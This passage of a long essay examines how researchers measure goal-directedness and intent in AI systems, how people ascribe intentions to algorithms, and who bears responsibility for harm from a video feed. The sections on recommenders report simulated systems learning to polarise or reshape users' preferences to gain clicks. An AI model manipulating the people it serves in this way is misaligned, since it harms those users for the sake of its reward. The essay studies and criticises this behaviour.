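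To calculate the number, a researcher first picks a goal and lists how an agent with that goal would behave at every level of skill, from random to perfect. At each level, the predicted behaviour is as random as that level of success allows, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the agent. The researcher then picks the prediction that best fits the real behaviour and measures how much better it does than guessing. For a single decision with n options, if π is the real behaviour and π* the predicted behaviour, the score is

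MEG = max E[log π*(D) − log(1/n)]

where D is the option the system takes, the average is over its real behaviour, and the maximum is over levels of skill. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

in natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score doesn't change if the researcher doubles the value of the cheese, and it is always zero for an outcome the system cannot affect.

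MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew it towards the edge. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, although the agent still moved perfectly, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. Similarly, an hour's viewing is poor evidence that a feed is directed at viewing time if almost any order of videos would keep people watching that long.

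The measure can also give the same score for different goals. A recommender that always shows B scores 0.69 for the goal of getting clicks over two steps. It also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting a click on the first video, because the user is less likely to click on B than on the alternative, and the measure treats avoiding an outcome the same as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark avoidance. Even then, the recommender would score 0.69 for the goal of showing B, since any system that always makes the same choice gets the highest possible score for the goal of making that choice. Researchers also have to choose which outcomes to measure, and the score can be misleadingly low if they leave out the one that matters. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as how much evidence of a goal the chosen outcomes provide, so a low score does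 not show that the system has no goal.

They also warn that two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves take them into different situations. They suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from coincidental ones. MacDermott and Tom Everitt, of Google DeepMind, worked on all three definitions, which helps explain why the definitions fit together well.

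### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

Several researchers have built recommenders that face a choice like the one between A and B. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike began with a very simple one. One action gave more reward immediately and the other gave more at the next step, and training was meant to make the system maximise only immediate reward. The researchers then added an outer loop that compared many learners and repeatedly copied the most successful. Some learners began to give up immediate reward for future reward, because the outer loop favoured those that had improved their own later circumstances. Moving learners between environments, so that none inherited the effects of its own earlier choices, prevented this in the simple test. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong outer loops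 also got better results by changing the users.

Companies run a similar outer loop when they test many versions of a feed and keep the one that brings the most people back. A ranking formula may score only the response to the next post, like the one-step system, while months of these tests select versions that change what people like.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated a system that recommended political posts and learned by trial and error to get as many clicks as possible over a long period. It consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations and then show them posts that suited their new views, which brought more reliable clicks.

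In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues tried to detect such effects before a system is released. They trained a model on simulated users' past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change those users' preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement can increase engagement by making preferences easier to satisfy. When they penalised the recommender for moving preferences outside a range they considered safe, such as the changes that would have happened anyway, it avoided manipulating the simulated users and still kept them engaged.

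In all three studies, the users' tastes changed according to rules the researchers had written. The results show that training can find and exploit an effect on tastes if one exists, but not how large the effect is in real people.

One proposal for removing a recommender's incentive to change its users is to reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on how the model is built. If engineers build it from past clicks, as they commonly do, it also reflects how people changed after earlier recommendations. A change in how people react would then change the model, which would change the recommender's policy, so the system could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

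Much less is known about deployed systems. In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a recommender used on YouTube that they had trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that can count later rewards as well as immediate ones. So some real feeds do take later rewards into account. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues found that a ranked feed can change people's opinions. But neither study shows that a deployed system chose an item because it would change someone. To find out, a company would have to retrain its recommender with the effect on tastes removed and see whether the rankings changed. It could try this in a simulation built from its own logs, which outsiders do not have.

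### Tests on language models

Language models are easier to test, because a researcher can change the situation by changing a sentence. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, that a user thought he was having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. It told him to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to take the aspirin if he wasn't allergic. On the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

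In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It kept hinting when the user said "apple" and stopped once the user said "banana", so it intended the user to say that word in particular.

In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, just as Louis did not know whom he had hit. Or the new sentence may have changed how the model weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. The same could be true of the ambulance,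 since a model might change its medical advice for someone about to see a paramedic even if it had not intended anything before.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied a different matter, which is how fully a model uses its abilities when someone gives it a goal. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) ÷ (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R* the result the model could get if it made full use of its abilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 by doing its best.

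In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings were often off by several per cent. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so two picked at random come to 15 centimetres on average. To estimate R*, the researchers asked the model simply to measure single blocks, recorded its errors, and simulated someone who made the same errors and then chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If this simulated builder averaged 18 centimetres and the model only 17, the model's score would be

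(17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15) ≈ 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even with at most five blocks. They could measure well when that was the whole task, but often took too few measurements when it was only one part. Telling them to try harder helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with close to full marks. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies.

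The lasting finding is that a model's ability and its goal-directedness can differ. But the goal in these tasks came from the researchers' instructions, so a high score shows that a model applies its abilities to the task it was given, not that it has aims of its own. In an earlier experiment that Ward and colleagues discuss, a program trained to collect a coin at the far right of a video game had learned to run to the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ran on to the end of the level. Any test that treated the coin as its goal would have given it a low score, although it was pursuing another goal very competently.

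Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader measure for regulators and developers. They set aside consciousness and treat intentionality as a pattern of behaviour with five features that courts and philosophers have used to recognise intent. The features are purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being prompted), commitment over time, and coherence between means and ends. Evaluators give each feature a score from 0 to 4 and take the average:

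score = (P + F + V + T + C) ÷ 5

An average below 1 puts a system at level 0, and an average of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an AI system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer. They give it an average of about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and recommend that the lawyer approve its key clauses.

Averaging is a problem because a system with no foresight and full marks for everything else would score 3.2 and also reach level 3, although it would be odd to say that something intends what it cannot foresee. Chiappetta and Mahari describe their test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated, and warn that a system might behave differently during evaluation. Their title is apt for recommenders, however, because in the example with two videos, the only difference between the system that changes a user's tastes on purpose and the one that does not is how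 many steps ahead the engineers programmed it to count.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example. If there is no cheese on the grid, moving at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that does not. If a stone replaces the mouse, the stone can only stay where it is, which is both the best and the worst it can do. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

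MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero when a system can't affect the outcome, which seems right for the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that on a grid with no cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so every mouse is equally directed at cheese. But if the number measures evidence, zero means only that we can't tell from this grid whether a mouse pursues cheese. The natural response is to test the mouse on a grid that has cheese.

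Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. The same run across the grid fits all of these goals. Developers of recommenders face the same problem. A feed that lengthens sessions may be directed at viewing time, viewing time on phones, or the number of advertisements viewers see. An experiment can distinguish any two of these goals, for instance by removing the advertisements, but there are always more descriptions to distinguish.

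Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these methods suit a single agent in a world that does not react to it. They imagine two mice that can see each other move. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated that reasoning. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A feed and its millions of users also adjust to one another, so an exact calculation for a real platform is infeasible.

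We might hope to avoid these problems by looking for the goal inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to try. The more capable a system is, the less we can infer about its objectives from its good behaviour, because a system with the wrong objective may behave well when that serves its purpose.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers will find goals in a network's weights. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into classes. They then trained other programs, some linear and some more complex, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that it can't be recognised from the weights.

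The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that. A network that sorts points takes no actions and adapts to nothing, so its task is a "goal" only in a loose sense. The weights also determine everything such a network does, so any difference in behaviour between the two groups must be in the weights, even if these programs could not find it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the programs' limitations may explain the result. They also examined raw weights, whereas the researchers they were criticising had used activations, the values that pass through a network while it runs.

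Their other argument against looking inside the system is better. A mouse may search for something yellow and so reliably find cheese, without anything in its head that represents cheese. What the mouse is directed at then depends partly on which things around it are yellow. Similarly, a recommender may respond only to patterns of taps that happen to come from tired people. An engineer who examined the model would find the patterns, but would need to know about the users to see that it was exploiting tiredness.

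Those who use these measures can reply that a number can be useful for prediction even if it depends on a model. Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept this reply, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. Kenton and colleagues had already conceded that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables a researcher includes. Once those variables are chosen, the result can still be right or wrong. A ship's speed also depends on whether we measure it against the water or the seabed, but two navigators who agree on which to use should get the same figure unless one makes a mistake. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the outcomes, the options and the possible changes can each predict what a system will do next and find out who was right.

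An engineer often needs only to predict how a system will respond to a change. For example, a test that measures viewing before and after midnight separately could predict whether a penalty on late viewing would only lead a video feed to move its most gripping videos to 11:30 p.m. The company could act on that prediction without deciding whether the feed's goal is long sessions, early sessions or something no one has thought to measure.

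## When people see intentions in algorithms and in groups

An engineer can find out what a feed is directed at by changing something and watching how the feed responds. Most people who say that a feed wants something have not run such a test. Researchers have studied why people talk this way and how literally they mean it. In a typical experiment, participants read a short story about a company, a robot or an algorithm, and the researchers vary one detail.

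### Companies and committees

Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, asked whether a sentence about what a company believes is just shorthand for talking about its members. They surveyed 116 students and staff at Yale. In one story, a community association must choose music for an event. Some members want punk and hate classical, others want classical and dislike punk, and the association settles on classic rock. Some participants rated whether the association preferred classic rock, others whether any member did, and others whether each member did.

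In the four stories of this kind, participants tended to ascribe the preference or the knowledge to the group but not to its members. Whether they were asked about the group or its members accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The pattern was reversed in the other four stories. In one, the members of a group that campaigns against the death penalty all like American history, so they start a history society with exactly the same members. Participants were much more willing to say that the members wanted to fight the death penalty than that the history society did.

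The music story resembles the panel of moderators whose rule can lead it to a view that none of them holds. Ordinary usage therefore seems to support Pettit's claim that a group's view is not shorthand for its members' views. But someone who says that the association "prefers" classic rock may only mean that it chose classic rock. Also, different people answered the questions about the group and about its members, so nobody had to attribute the preference to the group while denying it to the members.

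In a second experiment, 19 people lay in a brain scanner and read 180 short statements. Some were about a person, such as "George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was going down". Others replaced him with a company, United Food Corp., and others mentioned only statistics. Jenkins and colleagues looked at three brain regions that are usually more active when people consider what someone else thinks. The region most closely tied to beliefs, the right temporo-parietal junction towards the back of the head, responded more strongly to both the person and the company than to the statistics, and by almost the same amount. The effect sizes were 0.57 and 0.56, measured as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores.

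The pattern was similar when participants read no words like "sure" or "wants" and only had to predict, for example, whether George Hailwood or United Food Corp. would recall contaminated asparagus or cover up the problem. But with 19 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Jenkins and colleagues also concede that participants may have been thinking of the people inside the company. The scans are evidence of how people think about a company, and they don't show whether the company itself thinks.

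### Robots that know and algorithms that discriminate

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told the same story about a person, a company and a robot. Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season follows and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed. Each of 513 Americans read one of the twelve versions.

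Participants' ratings of whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and how much he was to blame depended heavily on what the story said he knew. They did not ascribe significantly more knowledge or desire to one kind of Jarvis than to another. In every version, they denied on average that he wanted to pollute the groundwater, even when he knew that he would.

Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might say a robot "knows" something without meaning it literally. They therefore asked participants to rate four wordings: that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" (in quotation marks), that he had information, and that he was aware. If people didn't mean it literally, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot. They did not, so Stuart and Kneer concluded that they could take what people said about the robot's knowledge literally.

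That conclusion is too strong. Half the participants had read in the story that Jarvis "knows this", so when they agreed that he knew, they may only have been repeating it. Participants also rated each wording separately, so someone who thinks that a robot merely stores information could agree with all four. The ratings of desire are more informative because the story did not mention what Jarvis wanted. But with only about 43 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference between the robot and the employee.

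Stuart and Kneer were surprised that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Participants also ascribed somewhat less knowledge to the robot after the harm, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when someone has been hurt, people look for a human to hold responsible, and so become less willing to treat the robot as the culprit.

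*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and colleagues, compares judgements of people and machines across dozens of scenarios. In one, a tsunami is heading for a coastal town, and whoever is in charge can either save half the people for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving everyone. When the gamble failed, participants judged an algorithm more harshly than a politician who had made the same choice. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that we tend to judge people by their intentions and machines by their results. This seems to conflict with the Jarvis story, in which a bad result reduced the robot's blame. However, the politician could get credit for trying to save everyone, whereas no one in the Jarvis story had a similarly good intention.

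Yochanan Bigman and his co-authors found a clear difference between people and machines when the wrong was discrimination. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), they adapted the true story of a hiring program that Amazon built and then scrapped. Participants read that a technology company hired almost no women because either a personnel specialist or a self-learning algorithm had given women's applications low ratings. In the second of the eight studies, 770 Americans then rated several statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree):

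| What participants rated | Algorithm | Person | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It, or the specialist, was prejudiced against women | 59 | 75 | 0.58 |
| It, or the specialist, intended not to hire women | 54 | 75 | 0.69 |
| Their own outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |

The lower ratings of prejudice statistically accounted for the weaker outrage. The effect on outrage was not significant in a first sample of 240, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more people and then found the effect. It also appeared in five further experiments, with effect sizes from 0.26 in a sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population to 0.80 in a sample of 122. The 0.26 estimate came from the largest sample and is probably the best guide to the effect's size among the general public.

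The average of 54 for the algorithm's intention is slightly above the middle of the scale, but the answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Many participants must have agreed that the algorithm intended not to hire women, and many disagreed. Some of those who agreed may have meant only that it rated women lower consistently rather than by accident.

Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to people's belief that algorithms lack a full mind. Another explanation is that participants were reasoning sensibly about causes. A specialist who keeps marking women down may well dislike them, while a program can do so because its training data came from a company that rarely promoted women. This could also help explain why participants judged the robot and the employee alike in the potato-field case. Knowing that a fertiliser pollutes requires only information, whereas prejudice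 usually involves dislike, and people may be more willing to attribute knowledge than prejudice to a machine.

Ignorance of the technology does not seem to explain the weaker outrage. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, the difference appeared in those who rated their knowledge of AI as average or high, but not in those who rated it as low. Participants in another of the studies also took the algorithm's makers into account, and were more outraged when the programmers were men at a company known for sexism.

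The algorithm did not shield the company completely. Before hearing of any discrimination, participants were already more outraged at a company that screened applicants by algorithm (a rating of 24) than at one that used a specialist (11). After hearing of it, they gave ratings of 65 and 60 respectively, which was not a significant difference. Companies also got less credit for good results when they used an algorithm. On a scale of praise and reward, participants rated the company 42 when an algorithm had favoured women and 51 when a specialist had.

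People give more sceptical answers when researchers ask about a machine's mind in general. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) had 975 participants rate 26 AI systems and other entities. They rated the AI systems' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants, and thought ChatGPT no more able to feel pleasure or pain than a rock. Yet they held a self-driving Tesla about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. So the same person might deny that software plans anything and still say after an accident that the car should have known better. The participants rated systems from early 2025 or before, and people may judge agents that work alone for hours differently.

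### What users say about their feeds

In these experiments, the researchers supply the agent and the story, whereas users of a feed have to decide for themselves whether anything is selecting what they see. In a 2015 study, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 Facebook users the posts that the site had left out of their feeds. More than half had not known that an algorithm was selecting posts. Some had noticed that they rarely saw posts from a friend or relative and concluded that this person was hiding posts from them. The paper takes its title from one of these users, who said she had "always assumed that I wasn't really that close to" someone.

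These users had mistakenly ascribed an intention to a friend, not to the feed. People can't ascribe intentions to a ranking formula they don't know exists. The pattern the users had noticed was real, and once they learned about the formula, many blamed the software for what they had taken as a snub.

For *The Algorithmic Imaginary* (2017), Taina Bucher interviewed 25 people who had written about Facebook's algorithm on Twitter. They tended to notice the algorithm when it seemed to know something they had not told it, or when it was badly wrong about them. One of her cases is the web designer Eric Meyer, whose young daughter had died in 2014. At the end of that year, Facebook offered him a cheerful review of the year with her picture in the middle, surrounded by drawings of people dancing. Meyer called this "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty" and wrote that he knew it was not a deliberate assault.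 He could experience the review as cruel without believing that anyone or anything had meant to hurt him.

TikTok users often have more to say about the algorithm because the app's main feed depends less on whom they follow. Angela Lee and colleagues (2022) found in interviews that users saw the feed as reflecting who they were, including sides of themselves that changed from week to week. Nadia Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed users who suspected TikTok of suppressing posts about race, body size or sexuality. Some deliberately liked and shared posts by people they thought the algorithm was suppressing.

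These interviews suggest that users say a feed "knows" them when it shows them something apt that they didn't ask for, and talk about what it "wants" when they are trying to please or resist it. Someone who posts videos for a living has a practical reason to ask what the algorithm wants this month. But the researchers interviewed small numbers of people, often chosen because they had already thought about algorithms, so the studies can't establish how common such talk is, or how many people who say "it knows me" would still say so if asked whether they meant it.

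### The words developers choose

Jichen Zhu and Fox Harrell argued in *System Intentionality and the Artificial Intelligence Hermeneutic Network* (2009) that an AI system appears to have intentions partly because its makers describe it that way and its users interpret it that way. They agreed with Dennett that such intentionality is not a technical property of the program. But in a later article, in Leonardo Electronic Almanac's *DAC09* (2012), they pointed out that his theory doesn't explain why people take the intentional stance much more readily towards a robotic toy dinosaur than towards Photoshop, when they can take it towards almost any artefact.

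Zhu and Harrell's main case is Copycat, a program that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed between 1984 and 1995 to solve puzzles about strings of letters. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqqrrr* change to? One answer is *pqqrrrr*, which comes from reading the one *p*, two *q*s and three *r*s as the series 1, 2, 3 and changing the last number to 4.

Zhu and Harrell read more than 200 pages by Hofstadter and Mitchell about Copycat and found two descriptions of the program. In the technical description, Copycat searches partly at random for a structure that relates the strings, and is more likely to stop when it has found a good one. In the other, Copycat "knows" the neighbours of each letter, "resists" bringing in numbers, and has desires and a personality. Its parts have a level of "happiness", and when a part's happiness drops too low, the program devotes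 more resources to it.

Hofstadter and Mitchell used such words more often when setting out the project's aims and explaining how fluid its analogies were than when describing its architecture and performance. Many of the words also have two meanings. Philip Agre, who worked in AI before becoming one of its critics, observed that a term such as "planning" has a formal computational definition, but that a researcher's sense of achievement depends partly on its everyday meaning. Someone reading a paper may understand the word in its everyday sense, even if the program satisfies only the formal one.

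In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He advised programmers to rename a function called UNDERSTAND something like G0034 and see whether they could still convince themselves or anyone else that it understood anything. Zhu and Harrell reply that AI researchers can't do without the vocabulary, because nobody would understand a program called G0034 until its maker explained what it was for. They are right that some explanation is needed, but it doesn't have to use the language of minds. For example, "Copycat tries other rules before it tries counting" conveys most of what "Copycat resists numbers" conveys.

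McDermott's test is easy to apply to a feed. Suppose a company's engineers call the output of their ranking formula "user happiness". A new colleague may believe that the system is trying to make people happy. If they had called it "expected minutes", she would be more likely to say that it is trying to keep people watching, even though the code and the rankings would be the same. This effect is plausible but not established, because Zhu and Harrell studied what developers wrote and did not test how readers reacted. An experimenter could test it by giving two groups descriptions of a feed that differ only in the names.

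### What agreement can and cannot establish

Searle could accept all these findings without changing his mind about machines. For him, whether a robot knows anything depends on the robot itself, so a survey can show only how people use the word "know". Stuart and Kneer make the same point about their own work, but they add that even mistaken blame could come to matter morally and legally if it became widespread.

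On Dennett's view, an interpretation succeeds if it reliably predicts behavior, and there is no hidden fact that a successful interpretation could get wrong. This makes it easier to confuse being interpreted as an agent with being one. But none of these experiments measured how reliably people's interpretations predict behavior. Participants rated how much they agreed with a sentence, and even those who predicted what United Food Corp. would do about its asparagus had no correct answer to compare their predictions with.

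The Jarvis story illustrates why agreement can't be enough. People tended to ascribe less knowledge to the robot after a dry season than after a wet one, even though the robot had spread the fertiliser before the weather came. If the robot knew whatever people say it knew, a drought in July could change what it had known in April. Anyone who accepts Dennett's view has to say that at least one group of participants was mistaken, and so needs a standard other than what people are inclined to say.

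The same difficulty affects attempts to score intentionality from behaviour. Chiappetta and Mahari say that when people do the scoring in their test, researchers will have to check that the scorers agree. This is a sensible precaution against careless scoring, but scorers who have all read that a system "plans" and "wants" may agree because they share the developers' vocabulary.

A better experiment would score users' predictions. Researchers could tell one group that a feed wants long sessions, give a second group the ranking formula in plain words, and tell a third only what the feed had shown in the past month. They would then change something, for instance by removing all videos longer than a minute, and ask each group what the feed would show next. Comparing the first group's scores with the third's would show whether describing the feed as wanting something helps users predict what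 it will show.

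## Whose intention counts when a deployed system does harm

People harmed by a video feed want to know who is responsible. Suppose a 15-year-old girl watches a few videos about dieting. The model has learned that people who finish such videos often go on to finish videos about stricter diets, so over one winter the feed shows her more and more of those, often past midnight. Eventually she eats so little that her parents take her to hospital. No engineer wrote a rule about dieting, and nobody at the company had heard of her.

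### Four views of one case

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, would consider the feed together with the people around it. In *Computer Systems* (2006), she argued that artefacts do have intentionality, because designers make them ready to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and they stay ready once the designers' work is done. But this intentionality works only in combination with that of designers and users. A computer system has no mental states and can't intend to act, so for Johnson it can't be a moral agent, and only people can be to blame. To judge what happened to the girl, we would have to consider what the engineers built the feed to respond to, how it responded, and that she was a child looking for something to watch when she tapped on a video.

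Johnson's account fits a feed less well than simpler artefacts, because much of what the feed does depends on what other users tap. Nobody put the link between mild diet videos and strict ones into the model. Johnson could reply that the engineers built a machine for finding such links and the company then offered it to teenagers. That is a good reason to hold them responsible for releasing it, but it doesn't show that anyone intended this link.

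Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders would say that the feed itself did the girl moral harm. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they defended a "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. A feed that keeps retraining arguably can change its own rules, unlike a thermostat. Whether something meets these conditions depends on how much detail an observer takes into account. On their view, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

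Floridi and Sanders then separate accountability from responsibility. In their view, the feed is accountable because the harm came from it, but it is not responsible in the way that a person with intentions is. Engineers can modify, disconnect or delete it without first establishing what anybody meant. This is a sensible policy for preventing further harm, but it offers the girl's parents very little, since a company may be content to delete one model and train another. It is also unclear what "accountable" adds, because mechanics already find and replace the faulty part after a crash without calling the part a moral agent.

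Christian List, whose theory of group agents allows companies to have goals of their own, sets a higher standard. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) says that an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has the information it needs to make them, and has control over its choices. He sees no reason in principle why a future robot couldn't meet all three conditions. The girl's feed doesn't meet them, because it only predicts what she will watch and sorts the results. The company may well meet them, since its directors can discuss whether it ought to show diet videos to children and then change what it does.

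In his paper on artificial intelligence, List concludes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if someone else has taken on the liability, or both. His examples come from transport, medicine, finance and the military, so it isn't clear that he would include a video feed. If he did, the company would probably agree in advance to pay for the harm, since it would be very hard to build a feed that functions as a moral agent. Engineers could subtract points from any video that a classifier marks as harmful, but they would still be the ones judging that such videos are bad for children.

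Many critics think that attributing intentions to software helps the companies responsible for it avoid blame. Rehak, who complained that calling software an agent hides the companies behind it, adds that operators adjust and correct a system whenever it stops serving their purposes, as people do with tools. He would direct any complaint about what a system says or does to the organisation that runs it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant similarly warned in 2017 that if AI systems were given legal personhood, a company could use one like a shell company, to hold the liability for harm without any money to pay it.

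The warning about legal personhood is strong, and the more general worry also has some support. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible. List's proposal doesn't excuse the company, however, because he would add the system's responsibility to whatever the people bear. Blame may also fall on whichever person is nearest to the harm, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. With a feed, the nearest people are the girl who kept watching and the parents who let her keep her phone.

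### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. Manufacturers can't predict what such a machine will do after it has learned, he wrote, so they can't fairly be held responsible for it. He called this a responsibility gap. Under List's more exact definition, adapted from Johannes Himmelreich, a gap exists when something we don't regard as responsible does harm, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been.

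Such gaps also arise without computers. In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy at every level, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. The courts were looking for a guilty individual, but the fault lay in how the company worked. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible might have closed the gap.

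List points out that the convenience of having a responsible party for every harm doesn't show that one exists. He imagines an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians in a town centre that ends in a stampede. People are hurt, but the walkers, the police and the council have all behaved properly, and the crowd is far too loosely organised to be a responsible agent itself. A company or a piece of software therefore has to qualify as a responsible agent on grounds other than convenience.

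The girl's case easily meets part of Himmelreich's definition, since we would certainly hold an adult responsible for bringing her stricter and stricter diet videos every night for a winter. It is much less clear that the case meets the requirement that nobody else is responsible. Matthias relies on the fact that the engineers couldn't predict what the feed would show her. But a brewery that doesn't test its bottles can't predict which one will burst, and we blame it for not testing. List also denies that unpredictability is enough to excuse a manufacturer. There is no responsibility gap if the company measured viewing time every day but never checked what its feed was showing to fifteen-year-olds.

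Johnson made a similar point about robots in 2015, arguing that whether anyone is responsible for what a machine does depends on the arrangements people make when they design and sell it, and that the machine's complexity doesn't settle the question. This seems right for most cases, although a real gap in responsibility could remain. If the company had tested its feed on the accounts of hundreds of consenting teenagers, consulted doctors, found nothing wrong, and released it, and the model had learned the link with dieting a month later, the harm would look more like the stampede. A rule that made the company pay anyway would compensate the girl, but it wouldn't mean the company had done wrong.

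### Reading an intention off a company's systems

Some legal rules apply only if the defendant knew or intended something. When the defendant is a company, courts have traditionally looked for an individual, usually a director or senior manager, whose state of mind could count as the company's. This is easy in a family firm, but in a large company the people who know about a harm may not be the ones who could stop it, and then no one person has the state of mind the rule requires.

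Elise Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, defends a different method, which she calls "systems intentionality". A company lacks a natural mind, so it deals with the world through systems of conduct, such as sales procedures, bonus schemes and software. Bant argues that these systems both reveal and constitute its state of mind. A judge can therefore determine a company's intention from what its systems are set up to do, without first finding a guilty employee.

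Bant explains this with the example of a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe from beginning to end shows that he means to bake a cake, and we don't need to know his thoughts to see this. The same is true whether he beats the eggs by hand or with a food processor, or has a bored relative help him. If he says he is making a cake but produces pancakes, he might have made a mistake once, but if he keeps omitting the same steps week after week, we should conclude that he means to make pancakes. Bant would likewise presume that a company knows the critical features of a system it operates successfully, and would require the company to prove that a result was a mistake.

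Australia's highest court, the High Court, considered the idea in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A private college offered vocational courses that the government paid for through student loans. The college knew that some people were signing up without understanding what they had agreed to, or for courses that didn't suit them. It then removed safeguards from its enrolment process that had reduced this risk. According to *high court on unconscionable conduct*, a note on the case by the law firm JWS, the college claimed and kept about 54 million Australian dollars for such students. The consumer regulator sued the college for unconscionable conduct and won.

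Two of the seven judges, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, separately used reasoning like Bant's to find that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. Gordon wrote, "Corporations 'think' and act through systems." Bant argues that two others, Simon Steward and Robert Beech-Jones, endorsed Gordon's analysis. Even so, this reasoning is not a settled rule. The legal scholar Jeannie Paterson noted at the time that five of the judges wrote separately, and Bant (2024) went too far in crediting the view to the whole High Court in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, a popular article published soon after the judgment.

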